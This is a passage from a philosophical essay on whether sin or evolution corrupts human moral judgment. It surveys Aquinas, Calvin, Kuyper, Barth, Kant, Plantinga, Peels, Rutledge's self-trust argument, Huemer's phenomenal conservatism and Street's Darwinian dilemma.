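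Some Protestants have accused Aquinas of exempting the intellect from the Fall. *Thomas Aquinas on Total Depravity and the Noetic Effects of Sin* quotes Francis Schaeffer, an American evangelical writer, as saying that for Aquinas the will was fallen but the intellect was not. Schaeffer's reading is hard to reconcile with what Aquinas says about the Germans.

Aquinas's position poses a problem for ethical theory because the safest knowledge is also the least informative. People who argue about McCloskey's sheriff agree that evil is to be avoided but disagree about which option is evil. Aquinas does treat some more specific knowledge as safe, however. Later in the *Summa* he says that nobody can be mistaken about the commands to love God and one's neighbour, and that even uneducated people easily see the reason for the Ten Commandments, although human judgment is occasionally led astray about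 them. Scholars dispute whether "led astray" means outright ignorance, and The Underground Thomist objects that this reading seems to make Aquinas contradict himself.

### Severe and mild passages in Calvin

John Calvin often sounds much more pessimistic in *Institutes of the Christian Religion*. He held that the Fall took away humanity's supernatural gifts, such as faith and love of God, and corrupted its natural gifts, including reason. He would not call a mind sound when it is "weak and plunged into deep darkness". In a passage reproduced by Monergism, an online library of Reformed theology, he adds that self-love blinds people and that they hardly begin to learn from natural law how God wants them to worship him.

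Elsewhere Calvin was milder, holding that reason, as a natural gift, could not be completely wiped out. Commenting on Romans 2, he found in the Gentiles "a certain knowledge of the law by nature". Reformation21's *Blog 47* quotes his definition of natural law as an awareness in the conscience that distinguishes "sufficiently" between just and unjust, so that people cannot plead ignorance. But a person can have enough of this knowledge to be guilty and still be unable to construct an accurate moral theory from it.

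Calvin partly reconciled these passages by arguing that people understand their duties to one another, in the second half of the Ten Commandments, better than their duties to God, in the first half. He was not always consistent, however, and Kincaid, in *Magisterial authority and competing theories of natural law in Calvin's Institutes*, finds differing claims in the *Institutes* about which half people can know by natural reasoning.

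Calvin also thought, with some reservations, that people judge general principles better than particular cases. Everyone condemns murder, but a man plotting to kill his enemy thinks of it as good. This view is close to Aquinas's, and to Butler's account of David. Mansfield (2021), in *Knowledge of the Natural Law in the Theology of John Calvin*, goes further, arguing that Calvin and Aquinas share a vision of natural law beneath their apparent disagreements.

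One of Calvin's examples of natural error shows how hard it is to tell which moral judgments sin has corrupted. He observed that people of excellent character think it absurd to put up with a tyrant if they can throw him off. He considered this a failure of natural judgment because God commands a patience that people find disgraceful. Many readers today, including many Calvinists, would say that the natural judgment was right. A theologian who points to a particular error relies on his own moral view or his interpretation of scripture, either of which may be wrong.

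### Believers and unbelievers

If sin corrupts moral judgment and God renews believers, believers ought to judge better than unbelievers. The Dutch theologian Abraham Kuyper made this contrast central to his account of knowledge. *How Sin Affects Scholarship* (Moroney, 1999) describes his view that regeneration, God's inner renewal of believers, divides humanity into two groups with different kinds of thinking. Believers hold that the world is in an abnormal, fallen state, while unbelievers take its present state to be normal, so they disagree in theology, philosophy, history and the other humanities. Kuyper exempted sense perception and formal logic, where he thought God restrains the effects of sin in everybody. A believer and an unbeliever can agree on how many coins are in a purse, and on whether an argument about them is valid, but disagree about who ought to have them.

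Moroney doubts the exemption, because psychologists have found that people reason fallaciously, and in their own favour, surprisingly often. He also objects that disagreements between scholars do not follow the line between Christians and everyone else. The same is true of moral disagreements. In nineteenth-century America, Christians used the same Bible to defend slavery and to attack it.

Kuyper could reply that regeneration is gradual and that believers still differ in temperament and circumstances, both of which he acknowledged. This protects his theory, but it also means that nobody can identify sound moral judges by asking whether they are Christians. Launonen (2021), in *Cognitive Regeneration and the Noetic Effects of Sin*, argues that anyone who blames natural biases such as tribalism on sin has to assume that God is restoring the minds of believers. Researchers can investigate whether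 believers are less tribal.

The Swiss theologian Emil Brunner replaced Kuyper's division with differences of degree. He held that sin hardly disturbs mathematics and the natural sciences, disturbs law and history more, ethics more still, and theology most of all. He thought there was no Christian mathematics, but that through Christ people find a different kind of marriage, family life and public justice. Moroney notices that Brunner moves without argument from how far sin distorts a subject to how far Christians and non-Christians disagree about it. Sin could distort a subject without causing disagreement, because it may distort Christians' thinking too, and both groups could then make the same error.

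In his 1934 pamphlet *Nature and Grace*, Brunner argued that sin had destroyed the content of God's image in human beings but not its form. In his view, people remain rational and responsible, so God can still address them, and they keep some grasp of his will through conscience and through institutions such as marriage and the state. Barth replied the same year with *No!*, in which he denied that fallen people have any capacity of their own for receiving revelation. He remarked that a man whom a strong swimmer has just saved from drowning should not boast that he helped by being a man and not a lump of lead.

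Barth had urgent reasons for refusing to compromise. Some German Protestants were claiming to find God's will in race and nation, and he thought Brunner's argument gave them an opening, although Brunner did not share their politics. The episode partly supports Barth's view of moral knowledge, since people who claimed to read the moral order from nature had read their prejudices into it. But people have read prejudices into scripture as well. Brunner replied with a strong argument that someone with no sense of responsibility could not understand the charge that he had sinned. Barth answered that God creates this understanding when he speaks. A believer who accepts that still has to work out what God has commanded, and needs some reason to think her interpretation is not distorted by sin.

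### Kant on radical evil

Immanuel Kant located the corruption in the will. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he argued that human nature contains a "radical evil", so called because it lies at the root of a person's choices. People have two kinds of motive, respect for the moral law and self-love. Evil consists in putting self-love above the law, not in self-love itself. A person who does this obeys the law only when it suits him. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business does what the law requires, but he would cheat if cheating paid better.

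According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant accepted that there are sinful acts and dispositions but rejected original sin. He insisted that people must somehow bring the propensity to evil on themselves, since otherwise they would not be to blame for it. He also denied that evil could destroy reason's awareness of the moral law. He thought human beings were neither animals, which act on impulse without that awareness, nor devils, which would know the law and rebel against it for the sake of rebelling.

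If Kant is right, people know the moral law however badly they behave, but he did not think they judge themselves well. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a tendency to quibble with the strict demands of duty and adapt them to one's wishes. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he added that people congratulate themselves on a clear conscience when only luck has kept them from doing harm. Self-deception of this kind could easily affect a person's intuitions about cases that resemble her own. Kant's confidence that the law stays clear to people depends partly on his conviction that they are responsible for their conduct, and someone who doubts their moral knowledge may doubt their responsibility too.

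### Where the damage falls

In Moroney's own model, how much sin distorts someone's thinking depends on both what they study and who they are. He expects sin to distort knowledge of God most, knowledge of human beings less, and knowledge of impersonal nature least. Sin is unlikely to distort a psychologist's work on how pigeons learn, more likely to distort her definition of mental health, and most likely to distort her explanation of why people worship. Her spiritual state and her communities also matter, and Moroney thinks such facts about the knower usually matter more than what she studies. He cites Nazi Germany and the Ku Klux Klan as communities whose sins distorted their members' thinking.

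The same sin can also affect individuals differently. Moroney imagines several biblical scholars who are all having affairs. One misreads the Bible, persuading himself that it does not condemn adultery. Another admits that it does but stops treating it as an authority, and a third avoids studying the subject.

Moroney concludes that nobody can predict with much accuracy how sin will affect a particular person's thinking. He is probably right, but then we cannot use his model to identify which intuitions to distrust. Moral judgments also do not fit neatly into his three kinds of object. Judgments about a stranger's debt and about one's own are both about human beings, but self-interest threatens to distort only the second.

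George Mavrodes, a philosopher of religion, doubted that such ideas have any practical use. He found it easy to think of sin when other people defended absurd theories, but he could not tell which parts of his own philosophy it had warped. He would need an undamaged faculty to find out, and he saw no reason to think he had one, or that he would recognise it. Moroney agrees that sin has damaged every faculty, but replies that people can still find some of their distortions by being self-critical and listening to others, especially those whose experiences and interests differ from their own. This works against errors that the critics do not share. The second scholar's colleagues may notice that his doubts about the Bible began with his affair, but they cannot correct him if they are all doing the same.

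In *The Basic Consequence*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the American Reformed philosopher Alvin Plantinga is more specific, holding that sin mainly damages our knowledge of God, ourselves and other people. Hatred makes someone think a whole group inferior. Resentment makes him suspect plots where there are none, and pride makes him exaggerate his achievements and overlook his faults. The damage need not come from his own sin, since upbringing and other people's testimony can also mislead him.

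Some of these errors are about facts, but they can still ruin a moral judgment. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbour means to kill him may attack first and call it self-defence, even if his principle about self-defence is sound. Plantinga thinks sin also damages knowledge of value. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that sin stops people from seeing what is worth loving and what is worth hating.

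Merold Westphal, another Christian philosopher, proposes as a general law that sinful desire distorts people's thinking more when the subject matters more to their own existence. If so, people will judge worst on moral questions whose answers would change how they live. The theologian William Abraham replies that such accounts risk leaving out grace, because if sin had damaged people's thinking completely and nothing repaired it, they could hardly know anything important about God or themselves. His reply gives a believer grounds for some confidence in her moral judgment, but only if she can trust her belief that God is repairing the damage.

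The Dutch philosopher Rik Peels argued in 2010 that there is no reason to think sin has any direct effect on moral cognition. He examined biblical passages about evil hearts, the tree of the knowledge of good and evil in Genesis, and what Paul says about the Gentiles in Romans 2 and Ephesians 4. He concluded that they show, at most, that sin has left the moral faculties working well enough for people to be responsible for what they do. He thinks people need revelation to recognise some wrongs as sins, but this concerns their relation to God, and someone can see that cruelty is wrong without seeing it as an offence against God. Peels also holds that sin gave people a new kind of knowledge, first-hand acquaintance with sin.

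Romans 2 suits this conclusion well, because conscience there is competent enough to accuse people. The best textual objection comes from Romans 1:28 and 12:2. In the first verse Paul says, with a play on words, that people did not see fit to acknowledge God, so God gave them up to an unfit mind. In the second he uses a related Greek verb when he urges Christians to have their minds renewed so that they can discern what is good. If people need renewed minds for this, sin seems to have damaged discernment itself. A defender of Peels could answer that the people in Romans 1 still know what their conduct deserves, and that discerning God's will may take more than ordinary moral judgment. This answer is reasonable, but it shows only that the texts do not prove direct damage, not that the faculty is healthy.

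Peels accepts that sin has indirect effects on moral cognition. Suppose an envious man's moral faculty is in good order, but envy keeps him from noticing anything good about his rival. His low opinion of the rival is poor evidence even though his faculty is sound. The third premise of the argument from corrupted judgment covers corruption from any cause, so indirect effects are enough to support it. Such effects may be easier to correct, though, because the man can still judge well when envy is not involved.

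The idea of damage also seems to require an earlier, undamaged state. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, who study the cognitive science of religion, argue that there is no empirical evidence of such a state, and that signs of violence among early humans and their relatives count against it. Peels, van Eyghen and van den Brink (2018), in *Cognitive Science of Religion and the Cognitive Consequences of Sin*, reply with two plausible ways to reconcile evolutionary explanations of religious belief with a historical Fall. The worry about moral judgment doesn't depend on who is right, because never having had a sound moral faculty wouldn't make human intuitions any more reliable.

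### Blame and the third premise

Theologians who believe that God justly condemns sinners have a reason to reject total corruption. It seems unfair to blame someone for an act she could not have known was wrong. Ligonier, an American Reformed ministry, gives a popular version of this argument about belief in God, saying that if sin had destroyed the faculty of reason, God could not condemn people for denying the truth. Mansfield finds the same reasoning in Calvin's ethics, which he thinks would be incoherent unless moral awareness had survived the Fall substantively intact.

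One objection is that people are sometimes to blame for their ignorance. A drunk driver may not see the red light, but he is responsible for getting drunk. Peels and colleagues similarly hold that people are derivatively responsible for beliefs they do not control, and the hard hearts of Ephesians 4 may be a case of this. But such responsibility has to begin with something the person could have avoided, and she could not have avoided blindness she inherited. Michael Rea, a philosopher of religion, discusses the principle that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. A theologian who accepts this principle can hardly say both that people inherit complete moral blindness and that they are to blame for what they do because of it.

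The argument from blame persuades only someone who already believes that people deserve blame. A sceptic could argue instead that nobody knows right from wrong, so nobody is blameworthy. Most people would find that hard to accept, but their reluctance is itself a moral intuition.

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes less than Mansfield's phrase suggests. Imagine a man who condemns 95 per cent of murders and robberies and only 5 per cent of harmless acts, but whose verdicts on disputed questions are no better than coin tosses. His likelihood ratio is 19 on murder and robbery and 1 on the disputed questions. He is plainly to blame if he robs someone, but he has no useful evidence about the questions on which ethical theories disagree. Blame requires people to know some moral truths, and these may be truths that every serious theory already includes.

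The third premise, that the faculty is corrupt, therefore means something different to each of these thinkers. Barth comes closest to accepting it without qualification, but he would reject the second premise because he bases ethics on God's command rather than intuition. Kuyper considers the third premise truer of unbelievers than of believers. Kant would reject it for the moral law but largely accept it for people's judgments about themselves. Aquinas accepts it for some secondary precepts. Calvin, in his milder passages, accepts it chiefly for duties to God and for particular cases in which desire interferes. Peels would accept it only for the indirect effects of sin.

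Moroney's moderate-sounding model is more threatening than Plantinga's dramatic one because partial corruption does the most harm when nobody can locate it. Plantinga identifies pride, hatred and resentment as things to look for, whereas Moroney thinks the pattern of distortion is largely unpredictable.

On Aquinas's view, and on Calvin's milder one, there is good reason to trust the intuition about the sheriff. Framing an innocent man and having him executed involves false witness and killing, which the second half of the Ten Commandments forbids. Both theologians thought that people could largely know that half without revelation. The intuition would then be evidence against utilitarianism. There is less reason to trust an intuition about how much the well-off owe to strangers, because the commandment to love one's neighbour does not specify an amount.

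## Whether distrust of one's own judgment refutes itself

Anyone who concludes that sin has damaged the human mind does so with a human mind. If the damage were total, nobody would have a reason to trust that conclusion. Rutledge (2018), in *Original Sin, the Fall, and Epistemic Self-Trust*, uses this difficulty to defend self-trust, the practice of relying on one's own faculties without first proving that they are reliable.

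### Rutledge's argument

In several passages of the Hebrew Bible, God orders the Israelites to wipe out whole peoples. In the first book of Samuel, for example, a prophet tells King Saul that God commands him to kill all the Amalekites, including the infants. Some scholars reject the plain reading of such passages because killing infants seems wrong. Others reply that the Fall has ruined human judgment, and that people who rely on such intuitions are remaking God in the image of man. Rutledge has encountered this appeal to the Fall more than once, and he wants to show that it fails even if the harshest version of the doctrine is true.

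He takes that version from Calvin's most severe remarks, though he thinks a milder reading of Calvin is fairer. He then imagines Sally, who has always thought herself generally trustworthy, though not infallible, at gathering and weighing evidence. She reads Calvin's *Institutes* and comes to believe that sin may have made her seriously unreliable. She now has a reason to doubt her faculties, but she acquired it by trusting them. She also cannot pass the problem to anyone else, because she has to decide for herself which of her reasons carries more weight.

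Sally might simply go on trusting herself after long and sober reflection, perhaps with less confidence than before. She might stop trusting herself for no reason at all, which Rutledge calls non-rational at best. Or she might try to reason her way to distrust:

1. If Calvin's understanding of original sin is correct, then my epistemic activities (such as weighing evidence and drawing conclusions) are not trustworthy.
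2. Calvin's understanding of original sin is correct.
3. So my epistemic activities are not trustworthy.

Rutledge asks whether Sally can rationally endorse this argument. If she can, she is trustworthy at least in following it, which contradicts its conclusion that she is not trustworthy. If she can't, she has no reason to believe the conclusion, even if it is true. Rutledge infers that her best course is to keep trusting herself. He concludes that no doctrine of the Fall, however strong, can make it improper for people to trust their intuitions, including their moral ones.

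Chevarie-Cossette notes that philosophers since Epicurus have used arguments of this kind against sweeping doctrines, objecting that we can have reasons to believe such doctrines only if they are false. Someone who knows this about a doctrine knows that it is either false or unsupported by reasons, and Chevarie-Cossette argues that believing it anyway is self-defeating.

Rutledge accepts that all intuitions are fallible, and that people should check whether motives unrelated to truth are swaying them. He allows that Sally may decide to give her intuitions less weight against a reading of scripture than she used to, or to defer to scripture on a moral question. She may also have reasons to distrust her intuitions that have nothing to do with the Fall. Rutledge insists only that adjusting the weights and choosing to defer are themselves acts of self-trust. An opponent could accept this and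 still tell him to give his intuition about the Amalekites very little weight.

### What the contradiction shows

Sally contradicts herself only if the conclusion covers all her thinking. Her original worry was only that she might be generally unreliable, and a generally unreliable person can still be right about some things. A man with a failing memory may correctly remember that his doctor told him it was failing. He can accept the diagnosis without contradiction, and he has good reason to start writing things down.

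Even against the extreme conclusion, Rutledge's argument concerns Sally's reasons and leaves open whether her faculties are reliable. Suppose a notice in a sealed room warns that the air contains a gas that makes everyone inside reason badly. If the notice is true, the people inside can't rely on their reasoning about it, but they are still breathing the gas. Anyone who reads the notice through the window has an excellent reason to ignore the opinions of the people inside.

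Rutledge accepts something close to this. He compares Sally with the inhabitants of a world in which a demon makes all experience misleading, and he thinks that learning of this possibility should make practically no difference to what they believe. They may be perfectly rational even though they are wrong about nearly everything. Sally may likewise be rational to trust her moral intuitions even if they are no better than the insensitive judge's in the table above, but permission to rely on them does not improve their likelihood ratio.

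A sceptic can also use the contradiction in a reductio ad absurdum. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Sally's faculties are trustworthy. They lead her to accept Calvin's doctrine, which implies that they are not trustworthy. An assumption that leads to its own denial is false, so her faculties are not trustworthy. The sceptic need not trust his own reasoning to offer this argument, because Sally already trusts hers. Hume noticed in the first book of his *Treatise* (1739) that such sceptical arguments have only as much authority as reason itself, so they lose force as they undermine it.

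The reductio shows that Sally has to give something up, but not what. She could give up Calvin's doctrine instead of her self-trust. That seems the better choice, since she has stronger grounds for thinking she can follow a three-line argument than for accepting the bleakest reading of Calvin. Rutledge's argument is therefore a good reason not to believe in total corruption, though total corruption could still be real.

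### Doubting one faculty and trusting the rest

But few of Rutledge's opponents need so sweeping a conclusion. Sally could argue that sin has corrupted moral judgment and that, if it has, her moral intuitions are not trustworthy. She needs only logic to draw the conclusion, and she has not questioned logic. A colour-blind man reasons in much the same way when a test shows that he confuses red with green. He stops relying on his impression that a wire is green but still trusts his hearing and his arithmetic.

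Rutledge mentions in a footnote that some theologians limit the damage to certain kinds of knowledge, but he focuses on the extreme view. He assumes that if Sally may trust herself in the worst case, she may plausibly do so in any better one. This is the weakest step in his argument. Sally cannot argue herself into distrust in the worst case because the doctrine leaves her none of the faculties she would need, but a milder doctrine would leave her those faculties. Kuyper's view that sin does not affect formal logic and Plantinga's account of more limited damage in *The Basic Consequence* therefore threaten her moral intuitions more than the harshest version of Calvin's view does.

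Rutledge could reply that Sally's belief in the doctrine may depend on moral judgment. Perhaps she believes that sin has corrupted her conscience because scripture teaches it, and trusts scripture because a perfectly good God would not deceive her. She is then relying on the intuition that a good being does not deceive people, and the contradiction returns on a smaller scale. This is a serious problem for many believers, but it does not affect someone whose distrust comes from psychology or history, though Katia Vavova has argued that distrust based on evolution risks turning into doubt about everything.

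### Reid and the common source of our faculties

It may still seem arbitrary to trust logic and distrust conscience, when both belong to the same human mind. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended the senses with a similar argument in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), reprinted with notes by William Hamilton in *The Philosophy of Reid*. Reid imagines a sceptic who tells him to give up any belief that he cannot ground in reason, including his belief in the objects he sees. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, when both came "out of the same shop", and adds that a maker who gave him one faulty faculty might have given him another.

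Reid's question is a good one to ask a sceptic who has no particular complaint against perception. But faculties with the same origin need not be in the same condition, and a man with cataracts can have sharp hearing. Christians who believe in the Fall also think the damage came after creation. Hamilton objects in one of his notes that if our nature deceives us about one thing, it is absurd to appeal to its truthfulness in support of another. Anyone who admits that one faculty is corrupt will have the same difficulty vouching for the others by citing their maker.

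A sceptic might answer Reid by distrusting reason as well. Reid gives three reasons for continuing to believe his senses. First, he can't stop believing them, any more than he can stop the earth from carrying him along. Second, if he could stop, he would walk into posts and end up in a madhouse. Third, looking back, he finds that this belief has not deceived him, and that without it he would have died in some accident long before he learned enough logic to doubt it.

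These reasons do not apply well to moral intuition. People can give up a moral belief that still seems true to them, as the utilitarians in Bedke's example have done. And a mistaken moral judgment does not usually hurt the person who makes it. A master who sees nothing wrong in flogging his servants may live comfortably into old age. When he looks back, he will probably still see nothing wrong, because he will judge his conduct by the same standards.

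According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid thought he could refute a sceptical hypothesis, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, by showing that it is no more likely than the common-sense belief it threatens. That seems a fair reply to the demon hypothesis, since nobody has any evidence for it. Critics of moral intuition do have evidence, such as the influence of self-interest on judgment, so a defender has to show that this evidence is weak or does not apply to the intuition in question.

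Later philosophers have defended self-trust without relying on a trustworthy maker. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), accepts that nobody can prove without circularity that their own faculties are reliable, and concludes that all inquiry requires some faith in oneself. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that it is still rational to trust oneself after discovering that no such proof is available. Both also hold that people who trust themselves should, to be consistent, give some trust to others, whose faculties are much like their own. If so, Sally's self-trust gives her a reason to take it seriously when someone equally careful has the opposite intuition, since the considerations that support her judgment also support his.

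### Phenomenal conservatism

Huemer (2007) defends a more general principle in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*: if something seems true to a person, then, in the absence of defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. "Phenomenal" refers to appearances, which include sights, memories and intuitions. *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), applies the principle to ethics. One of his examples is the intuition that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit.

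Huemer argues that denying the principle is self-defeating. Apart from cases such as self-deception and leaps of faith, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them. But a belief is justified only if the person holds it because of something that justifies it. Huemer imagines a man called Henry, who stubbornly rejects compelling arguments for evolution but finally accepts it because his tarot card reader tells him it is true. Henry's belief is unjustified even though he had good reasons available. If appearances justify nothing, all our beliefs are unjustified for the same reason as Henry's, including the belief that appearances justify nothing.

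Several philosophers dispute Huemer's argument. Mizrahi objects in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments* that defenders of rival theories can construct matching arguments, so Huemer's argument gives no special support to his own theory. Beillard (2016) argues in *Phenomenal Conservatism, Reflection and Self-Defeat* that either Huemer's principle is incompatible with his claim that its rivals are self-defeating, or belief in the principle is self-defeating too.

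For moral judgment, the most important objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who holds that some kinds of appearance justify beliefs and others do not. BonJour's own doubts concern the senses, but someone who distrusts only her conscience could say the same about moral intuition. Huemer replies that accepting some appearances and rejecting others requires a relevant difference between them. Otherwise a philosopher could escape self-defeat just by declaring that no appearance justifies any belief except the appearance that this declaration is true. Huemer sees no such difference between moral intuitions and the intuition, which nearly everyone accepts, that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green at once. He therefore thinks it would be arbitrary to give moral intuitions no initial trust.

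Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism applies only "in the absence of defeaters", so it allows for evidence of corruption. Good evidence that sin or self-interest distorts people's moral intuitions but not their intuitions about colour would be a relevant difference between the two, and would defeat only the moral intuitions. The principle therefore puts the burden of proof on those who distrust moral intuition, but it does not show that they cannot meet it.

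### Circularity and tainted causes

BonJour also asks for some reason to think that beliefs based on appearances are likely to be true. Huemer replies that if we made this demand of every source of belief, we could never trust anything. He adds that he can meet one version of the demand from within his own theory. For example, it seems to him that there is a table in front of him and that two and two make four, and both are true. When he considers such examples, it seems to him that his appearances are mostly correct.

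This reasoning is epistemically circular, meaning that it relies on a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable. Any faculty could pass such a test. Suppose the inverted judge in the table, to whom permissible acts seem wrong more often than wrong acts do, checks his record by consulting his intuitions again. He concludes that every act that had seemed wrong to him was wrong, and so gives himself a perfect score. A sound judge would do the same, so the score doesn't show which kind of judge a person is.

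Huemer has better replies in *Moral Knowledge*. First, nobody can check the general reliability of memory without using memory, or of introspection without introspecting, yet we are quite certain that we have thoughts and feelings. Second, people can check their moral intuitions in ordinary ways. Someone who has the intuition that abortion is wrong can ask whether other people share it and whether it fits his intuitions about similar cases. Unlike the judge's self-examination, these are checks that an intuition can fail, and Huemer says that many do. Passing them is therefore some evidence for an intuition, though a mistake that everybody makes about all the similar cases would also pass.

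An unjustified belief or attitude can affect how things appear to us. Huemer's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an example by Susanna Siegel. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. If she doesn't know that her belief has influenced what she sees, Huemer's principle implies that the look of his face gives her some justification for thinking he is angry. Her groundless belief has then helped to justify itself. A landlord's contempt for his tenants might similarly make it seem fair to him to evict them in winter.

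Defenders of the principle have tried to explain away the oddness of this result. Matthew Skene suggests that Jill is irrational but her belief is rational. Chris Tucker suggests that she has justification but is still to blame and lacks something else needed for knowledge. Both replies are plausible as long as Jill is unaware of the cause. Once somebody tells her about it, she has a defeater. Sally has already read Calvin, so she knows about the alleged cause and has to decide how good the evidence for it is.

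Peter Markie suggests that an appearance may justify a belief only when certain background conditions hold, whether or not the person knows about them. If one of these conditions is that the person's faculty of judgment is sound, someone with corrupt judgment gets no justification from her intuitions, even before she has any reason to doubt them.

Phenomenal conservatism also implies that appalling intuitions provide some initial justification. Michael Tooley imagines someone to whom it seems true that he should kill everybody who rejects a certain religion. Huemer accepts that this person would have some justification if he had no defeaters. He replies that any real person would have defeaters, such as the knowledge that religious beliefs tend to follow upbringing. He adds that a belief with such serious consequences may need far more justification before anyone acts on it. These replies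 are sensible, but they do not favour Rutledge in the dispute over the Amalekites. A reader to whom the massacre seems right starts with the same kind of support as a reader to whom it seems monstrous, so they need another way to tell whose judgment is corrupt.

### Deferring to a better judge

A person who distrusts her own moral judgment may prefer to follow scripture, church tradition, or someone wiser. But she has to use that same judgment to decide which authority to follow. Kant makes this point in the *Groundwork* when he argues against deriving morality from examples. He says we must compare even Jesus with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. If that ideal is corrupt, we cannot rely on the comparison.

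A believer who follows Jesus because of his miracles still needs to judge his character. A miracle would at most show that he had extraordinary power, and a powerful being could be wicked. To treat his commands as a guide to what is right, she needs some reason to think him good or at least truthful.

Not everybody chooses an authority. Reid points out that he believed his parents and tutors by instinct, long before he could imagine that they might deceive him. When he was old enough to reflect, he found that they had been honest and had wished him well, so he went on trusting them. A child who grows up with a scripture or a church may begin the same way. She uses her own judgment later, when she has doubts and must decide whether to keep trusting it.

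The best answer to Kant is that a poor judge can often recognise a better one. A weak chess player may be unable to find the winning move but can easily see who wins the games. Zagzebski's account of authority relies on this ability. She holds that it is reasonable to believe something on another person's authority if one conscientiously judges that doing so is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out alone. A person can make that judgment well even if she is bad at working out the answers.

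Some invented figures show how much skill in choosing advisers is necessary. Suppose Sally judges 55 per cent of hard moral cases correctly when she decides alone. She can consult one of two advisers, one who judges 80 per cent of them correctly and one who judges 30 per cent correctly. If she has a 70 per cent chance of picking the better adviser and always follows the one she picks, she can expect to be right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 of the time, which is better than deciding alone. If she picks by tossing a coin, she can expect to be right 55 per cent of the time, the same as deciding alone. If her corruption attracts her to bad advisers, so that she picks the better one only 30 per cent of the time, she can expect to be right only 45 per cent of the time.

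So whether deference helps depends on whether the fault that spoils her moral judgments also spoils her choice of adviser. In chess, anyone can see who has won, but there is no such record of who has been right about ethics. She can still look for signs that take little moral insight to recognize, such as whether an adviser knows the facts, has a stake in the answer, or applies the same standard to friends and enemies. These signs will help her if her fault is self-interest or haste, but they will help less if she is cruel and sees mercy as weakness, because an informed, disinterested and consistent adviser may be cruel too.

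The scholar who tells Rutledge to follow the text about the Amalekites has also relied on his own judgment. He has concluded that the command came from God, that God's commands are a guide to what is right, and that he has understood the passage correctly. To show that deference is better, he would have to show that these conclusions, taken together, are more secure than the intuition that killing infants is wrong. He cannot show this by appealing to the doctrine of the Fall, because it casts the same doubt on his reading of scripture.

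## Evolution as a source of corruption

A person can distrust human moral judgment without believing in the Fall. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. To them, sparing a brother might seem as wrong as framing an innocent man seems to us. If our intuitions depend on our ancestors' circumstances in the same way, it is unclear why we should trust them more than those people should trust theirs.

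Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. It is harder to dismiss as self-refuting than Sally's worry about sin, because the evidence for it comes from fossils, animal behaviour and statistics, which a person can assess without relying on her conscience.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used a version of the argument against realism. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. An animal that treated danger as a reason to do something would soon die, and one that felt it should attack its offspring would leave few descendants. People almost everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favors, and that they may shun or punish someone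 who has harmed them on purpose. These are the attitudes one would expect if selection had shaped them. Street adds that chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies, since they help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

Street thinks selection directly shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than moral beliefs themselves. Language and reflection came later, and people can disown a tendency once they notice it. But she argues that if the tendencies had been very different, people's considered judgments would have been different too. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If people had inherited the feelings that go with this behaviour, they would probably judge infanticide differently.

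Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truths they believe in, and Street argues that both possible answers raise problems for realism.

If realists answer that the evolutionary pressures on our values have no relation to moral truth, they should conclude that most human moral judgments are probably mistaken. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. People could have held countless other sets of values, so it would take an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have led them to the true one.

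Realists can answer instead that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that the ability to respond to reasons might have helped humans as speed helped cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival, the adaptive link account, holds that moral judgments helped our ancestors simply by making them act in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Someone who thinks she ought to repay favours will repay them and so keep her allies, whether or not repaying favours is a duty.

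Street prefers the adaptive link account to the tracking account partly because it is simpler, since it needs no moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire helps an animal avoid harm, but wrongness is not a physical danger, so it is harder to see how noticing it would help. The adaptive link account also explains more, including people's strong tendency to favour their own group, which would have directed their help towards relatives and others likely to return it. The tracking account could explain this tendency only by claiming that outsiders really do matter less, which fewer and fewer people believe.

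Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should stop making moral judgments. If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, then selection helped to shape the truth when it shaped the attitudes, and there is no coincidence to explain. The drawback is that, on this view, Darwin's bee-like people would make no mistake in killing their brothers if they held their values consistently and after full reflection. Anyone who thinks they would still be wrong has a realist intuition and has to answer Street's dilemma.

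Perhaps the most promising realist answer is to identify moral facts with natural facts that clearly mattered to our ancestors. David Copp, for example, holds roughly that an act is wrong if the moral code that best serves society's needs prohibits it. People who could recognise such acts might have lived in more successful groups, so selection might have favoured accurate moral judgment. Street replies that the bee-like people could identify wrongness with some other natural fact, and a realist still has to explain how selection led us, and not them, to the correct identification. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. But even if selection favoured some accurate moral judgments, the bias against outsiders suggests that it favoured some inaccurate ones too.

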